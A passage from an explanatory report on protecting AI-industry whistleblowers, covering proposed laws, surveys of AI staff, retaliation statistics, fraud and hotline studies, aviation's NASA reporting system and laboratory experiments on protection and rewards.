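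AIWI also wants S. 1792 to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Without this, an insider has no protected next step if a regulator ignores their report. Regulators may lack the staff to understand a technical warning, and some would rather not embarrass a company the government depends on. The EU's three-month deadline helps, but a company could release a dangerous model long before then.

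The main objection is that wider laws would shield people who leak secrets or make weak claims. Under the EU directive, for example, an employer that fired a poor performer would have to justify the dismissal in court if the employee had sent a safety memo alleging a breach on reasonable grounds. This would be expensive even for an honest employer, and some managers would probably keep poor performers to avoid it. A researcher could also publish a model's design and describe it as a safety warning.

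Industry groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while Anthropic supported it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. But the groups opposed the whole bill, which also included reporting duties and fines, so their opposition shows little about how employers view the whistleblower rules.

Existing laws limit abuse in several ways. The EU requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, so it wouldn't excuse someone who broke into an executive's email to gather evidence. Under SB 53, a company can still dismiss an employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, even while a court's temporary order is in force.

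The objection about leaks is also much weaker against some reforms than others. If California protected every employee and contractor, the secrets would still go only to the officials and managers who can receive them now. Adding evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements would create a slightly larger risk. Protecting statements to the press would carry the most risk, because nobody can take back a published secret.

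For press disclosures, American lawmakers could borrow the EU's requirement that the person reasonably believe each disclosure is necessary to expose the problem. An employee could then reveal that a model failed a test of whether it would help someone make weapons, but could not publish the method used to train it. The rule would be hardest to apply when the training method is itself the hazard.

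## Surveys, records and experiments on what makes staff report

Laws and policies uncover hazards only if employees use them. No published study has measured whether a dismissal at an AI company made the remaining staff report less. The closest evidence comes from surveys, records of fraud cases and hotlines, an aviation programme that collects reports of pilots' mistakes, and laboratory experiments. Most of this evidence concerns rule-breaking, whereas an AI safety concern is often a forecast about a system that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

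### What AI staff know about their channels

AIWI has run an anonymous survey of staff at frontier AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave interim results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Topic | Interim result |
|---|---|
| Their company's reporting policy | 55% didn't know it existed, at companies that say they have one |
| Judging whether a risk is serious | About half had low confidence in their ability to do so |
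| The government | Nobody was confident that officials would understand a report or act on it |
| Outside help | Over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers |

Most respondents had also received no training on how to report. Some didn't know whether their company allowed them to take a concern to the board. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had taken one to OpenAI's board. He was testing GPT-4 for the company before its release and thought the testing team was too small and too weak. By his account, OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme.

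AIWI sent the survey through its own network and later added a public call for responses, so the respondents may not be typical. People who know a whistleblower group should be more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such groups, so awareness of outside help could be even lower among staff as a whole. The unanimous distrust of government is weaker evidence if the sample was small. If 10% of staff did trust officials, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about 12% of the time. Awareness may also have improved since the interviews, because only OpenAI had published its policy by then.

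The result about judging risks probably matters most for AI. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that something is wrong, but an engineer who sees a model behave oddly in a test may not know whether it is a bug, a known quirk or an early sign of something dangerous. One respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. An engineer who is unsure might get more help from a knowledgeable colleague, or an outside expert they could ask in confidence, than from protection against retaliation, which wouldn't help much.

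AIWI and Coventry University are running a larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because respondents are anonymous, it is hard to check that they work at these companies. AIWI asks trivial questions that only an employee would be likely to answer correctly, and checks for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata, but on the same page it describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean two different things by "metadata", but the apparent contradiction could easily lead a nervous employee to abandon the survey. All questions are optional, including the one about the employer, so the promised report may not be able to compare companies. AIWI says it doesn't intend to rank them.

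*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the firm Movchan Agency. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

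The 82% figure is a poor measure of how often AI workers stay silent. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count. It also asked whether this had *ever* happened. If people stayed silent about one concern in five, 83% of them would have done so at least once after eight concerns. And "AI workers" can include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. The respondents' reasons are more informative, because laws against wrongful dismissal offer poor protection against losing equity or being shut out of a small industry.

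Staff seem to have concerns to report. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant worry about safety among workers at leading AI companies. A study of engineers elsewhere, summarised in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, found that workplace culture stopped them from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers now plan a larger survey to test this.

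In companies that use AI but don't build it, pressure to adopt the technology may keep employees quiet. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a survey report which warned that this pressure could discourage people from mentioning AI's mistakes, in case managers thought they were resisting innovation. The FDA reviewers who complained about Elsa worked under similar pressure.

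### Retaliation in large workplace surveys

Surveys outside AI are much larger. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), a nonprofit, asks employees in many countries whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it and what happened next. In its 2023 survey, 46% of those who reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020, according to Jaeger. ECI warns that fewer people will report misconduct if employers don't protect those who do.

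In ECI's own figures, high rates of reporting sometimes accompany high rates of retaliation. In the United States, a record 69% of employees who saw misconduct in its 2018 survey said they had reported it, while retaliation had doubled in two years, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). India had the highest rates of any country for both reporting (82%) and retaliation (74%), according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*.

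These numbers don't show that retaliation encourages people to speak, because the retaliation rate covers only people who reported something and so depends on who reports. Suppose that 80 out of 100 witnesses in a workforce report, some making serious accusations against managers, and 20 of them face retaliation. The retaliation rate is 25%. Managers then punish one employee publicly to deter the others. The next year only 30 witnesses report, mostly about small matters, and three face retaliation. The rate has fallen to 10%, even though staff are more afraid to report. An AI company that cited a low retaliation rate as a success would also need to show that people were still bringing it serious concerns.

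The 46% figure also covers a wide range of harm, and much of what people call retaliation is milder than dismissal, such as a cold manager or a dull assignment. In the updating model, an employee who would gain 15 units from reporting and lose 100 from punishment stays silent once the risk of punishment passes 15%. With those values, almost nobody at a typical company would report anything. If the average loss were 20 units, the employee would accept a risk of up to 75%.

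Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) has an even larger sample, with more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies in 58 countries. Half of the employees who witnessed misconduct didn't report it. Part of the data comes from companies competing for Ethisphere's own award for ethical business (Ethisphere, 2025). Those companies presumably take ethics more seriously than most, so the share of witnesses who stay silent may be higher elsewhere.

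It is less clear why they stay silent. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, cites a finding, apparently from the same survey, that 59% of those who wouldn't report misconduct feared retaliation. More than a fifth of employees who knew their employer had a policy against retaliation doubted that the employer would enforce it. AI companies that have spent the past two years improving their documents may therefore find that some staff still don't trust them to follow through.

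In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees against their agencies, surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to employees than fear of an unpleasant consequence. Saving lives also mattered more to them than punishment or reward. About a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

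The two surveys can be reconciled because the board asked a whole workforce what would matter to them, while the 59% figure describes only people who would not report. Fear could easily be the main obstacle for that group even if most of their colleagues care more about results. People also like to think of themselves as brave, so a survey answer about saving lives probably overstates how many would risk their jobs. Still, Colleen Taylor's experience with Robodebt fits the board's finding. Nobody is known to have punished her, and she gave up because nothing changed.

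For AI hazards, the main weakness of these surveys is that their questions are about "misconduct". An engineer who thinks a model will soon be too capable to control may truthfully answer that they have seen no misconduct. That engineer would then count toward neither the reporting rate nor the retaliation rate. A survey of AI staff should have separate questions on broken rules, skipped tests and dangers that no rule covers.

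### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Surveys rely on what people say about themselves, but economists have also worked backwards from known wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that an outsider or an employee discovered, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

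In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities as a result. That percentage is based on few people, because even 17% of all 216 frauds would be only about 37 cases, and not all of the employees gave their names. It also relies on the employees' own allegations. Still, it is hard to dismiss, because the alleged frauds at their companies were serious enough to reach the courts.

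Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of between 43% and 57% of the people in the 30 famous cases they studied, and that four people received death threats. According to AIWI, three of the six named technology insiders it follows have founded organisations, while Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but still can't find work.

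| People studied | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|
| US civil servants identified as the source of a report, 2010 | About a third |
| Employees worldwide who reported misconduct, 2023 | 46% |
| 30 famous whistleblowers | 57–67% (as judged by the researchers) |
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% |

The retaliation rate rises with the damage the disclosure did to the employer. Famous cases are famous partly because the employer retaliated, which inflates the rates in the lower rows. But a company also has more reason to punish someone who exposes a large fraud than someone who reports a colleague's expenses, so the pattern may be partly real. If it is, an AI researcher with evidence that a flagship model is unsafe should expect worse treatment than the average hotline user.

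The fraud study also has evidence on whether money encourages reporting. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This option is most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as having more staff who see the bills, but the size of the gap suggests that many employees in other industries knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

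A fraud leaves a trail of documents, and a court or settlement often establishes roughly what happened. No such record exists for a warning that a future model might escape its developer's control. If the company takes the warning seriously and fixes the problem, no harm occurs, just as none would have occurred if the warning had been wrong. A study designed like this one could therefore find only the AI hazards that had already caused a scandal.

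The delay is another problem. Wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample was usually ongoing and typically lasted about three years, although most of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. Leading AI companies replace their models in much less than three years.

### Companies with busy hotlines

Most reports never become public, so the best evidence on them comes from hotline records. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, using the records of NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. They compared how heavily each company's staff used its system with what later happened to the company in court.

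An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the difference between an average company and one with fairly many reports, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

Companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, although many managers would take a flood of reports as a sign of a badly run company. More likely, every large company has problems and only some hear about them in time. But well-run companies may simply have both trusting employees and fewer lawsuits, in which case pushing staff to use a hotline wouldn't reduce lawsuits. The researchers could adjust for differences such as size, but not for everything that makes a company decent to work for.

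AIWI cites this research in its campaign for AI companies to publish their policies. It also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money through misconduct, a third estimated that they had traced more than 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. The hotline records are much better evidence, because EQS sells reporting software and its survey relies on the companies' own estimates.

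Even good hotline data provide little information about technical hazards. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, an article on NAVEX's 2025 figures, notes that complaints about rude or corrosive behaviour make up a major share of reports worldwide. An AI company's hotline could receive many reports but none about its models. Outsiders could learn about AI safety from the company's figures only if it counted reports about its models separately.

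Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the hazards that matter most in AI. Koch says that one frontier company's monitoring for misuse was broken for three or four weeks after a major release. An engineer who reported this on the first day would have done the public a service. But if nobody misused the model in those weeks, the company would have faced no lawsuit either way, and the report would have made no difference in a study that counts lawsuits. AI companies would need to track something closer to the hazard, such as how many days it takes to fix a reported fault.

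That would take records that AI companies may not keep. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed a score of zero on whether they regularly measure the outcomes of reports, including how often the people who made them suffered retaliation.

### How aviation collects near misses

For half a century, people in aviation have reported hazards before anyone was hurt. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

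The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore kept paying for the programme but handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It works like this:

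1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew writes to NASA about something unsafe, which can be their own mistake.
2. Analysts with experience in aviation read the report and may call the person for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and send back the slip that carried the person's name, stamped with the date. The slip is the person's proof of having reported.
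4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.
5. If the FAA finds out about a violation by other means, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days.

The immunity covers only accidental violations, so a pilot who flies drunk can't get it by reporting to NASA. It also excludes crimes, accidents, cases that show the person isn't qualified to fly, and anyone the FAA found in violation during the previous five years.

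NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years, and says it has never exposed anyone who sent one. Nobody can say exactly how many of these reports were sent because of the immunity, since there was no comparison group of pilots without it. The false start in 1975 is still useful evidence, because the programme became widely trusted after a neutral body took over the reports, while the regulator and the pilots stayed the same.

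For AI, the system's most attractive feature is that a report doesn't have to describe a violation and can simply point out a confusing chart. Under most whistleblower laws, an engineer has to work out whether a strange test result points to something illegal, or dangerous enough to qualify, before knowing whether it is safe to report. In a version for AI, engineers could report the result first and let specialists judge it. This would also help the half of AIWI's respondents who doubted their own judgement.

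Aviation's practice of removing names from reports would be harder to copy. It works because thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft into the same airports. Koch thinks only a few thousand people worldwide can see the most serious AI problems, so even an anonymised description of a test could reveal who reported it. The operator could combine similar reports from several companies before releasing anything, but that takes time and depends on receiving enough of them.

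The immunity also protects pilots only from the regulator, by stopping it from taking their licence. An airline can still discipline them, whatever NASA promises. AI researchers have no licences and mostly fear their employer, so a similar system for AI would need companies to agree, or the law to require, that nobody loses a job for filing a report. Tomek Korbak's account of why OpenAI dismissed him suggests that sending reports to a neutral evaluator isn't enough without that protection.

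### Protection and false reports in the laboratory

Unlike field records, experiments can show what would have happened under a different rule, because researchers decide which rule each participant faces. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran such an experiment in *Whistleblower protection: Theory and experimental evidence* (2020) to test the complaint that protection encourages bad employees to invent accusations.

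Each participant played an employer, an employee or a prosecutor. The employer could break the law for profit. The employee knew whether the employer had done so and could make a true or false report. The prosecutor saw the report without knowing whether it was true, and decided whether to investigate. Employees differed in productivity, and employers had a reason to dismiss unproductive ones. An unproductive employee was therefore tempted to make a false report if reporting prevented dismissal.

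The researchers compared play without protection to play under strict protection, which covered an employee only if the accusation turned out to be true, and loose protection, which also covered an employee who merely claimed to believe it. Protection led to more reports of real misconduct, but loose protection also led to more false reports. These made each report a weaker signal to prosecutors, which reduced the benefit of the additional reports.

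A hypothetical example shows why this matters when investigators can't look into every report. Suppose 20 of 100 employees have seen real misconduct. Without protection, six of them report it and one other employee files a false report. With loose protection, 16 of the 20 report it, but 16 other employees file false reports. A prosecutor who can investigate only seven reports would find six real cases without protection. With loose protection, a prosecutor choosing seven reports at random would find three or four on average. If the prosecutor could investigate every report, loose protection would be far better, because it would lead to 16 real cases instead of six.

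This supports employers' worry that any memo about AI risk could protect its writer from dismissal. It also suggests that regulators need enough technical staff to check reports before lawmakers widen the protection. But real laws are stricter than the rule in the experiment. California and the EU both require reasonable grounds, so a court can examine the employee's evidence, whereas nobody in the experiment had to produce any.

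The experiment's idea of a false report is the part that fits AI hazards least well. The researchers knew whether each employer had broken the law, so every report was either true or false. If a careful engineer reports ten hazards, each with a 20% chance of causing serious harm, on average eight will never cause it. Those eight reports weren't lies, and the engineer was right to make all ten. The strict rule, which protects only people who turn out to be correct, would leave the engineer unprotected for most of the ten. A more sensible test for forecasts is whether the evidence justified the concern when the engineer reported it.

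### Money and public approval

Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo studied motives instead of protection in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). In their laboratory experiment, a manager could make money for the firm by breaking the law, which harmed other participants representing the public. An employee who knew about it could report the manager at a personal cost. The researchers varied whether a successful report earned a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval of the employee's choice, and how well the public could see the harm.

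Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report. The experiment found no substantial sign that money discouraged people who would have reported out of duty, as some psychologists and economists had expected because such people might not want to look greedy. Beri and Baker's cases are consistent with this finding, since at least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive and 27% also had a financial one, even though rewards were rarely available.

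Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting fine, perhaps the 10–30% that American financial regulators pay. That works where fines are large. California's SB 53 doesn't offer a reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The same percentage of that would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than the equity of about $1.7 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule would also receive nothing, because there would be no fine.

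Employees reported more often when the public could judge them and could see the harm the firm was doing. When the harm was harder to see, the prospect of being judged made them less likely to report, apparently because they expected people to disapprove of a colleague who informed on the boss for no obvious reason.

Laboratory participants play for modest sums, so the size of these effects wouldn't carry over to someone with a mortgage and unvested shares. The direction of the second effect seems plausible for AI, though. This is discouraging, because warnings about future models are most useful early, when the public can't see any harm and is most likely to think they're exaggerated. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a warning is easier to understand and probably easier to give, but some of the harm has already happened.
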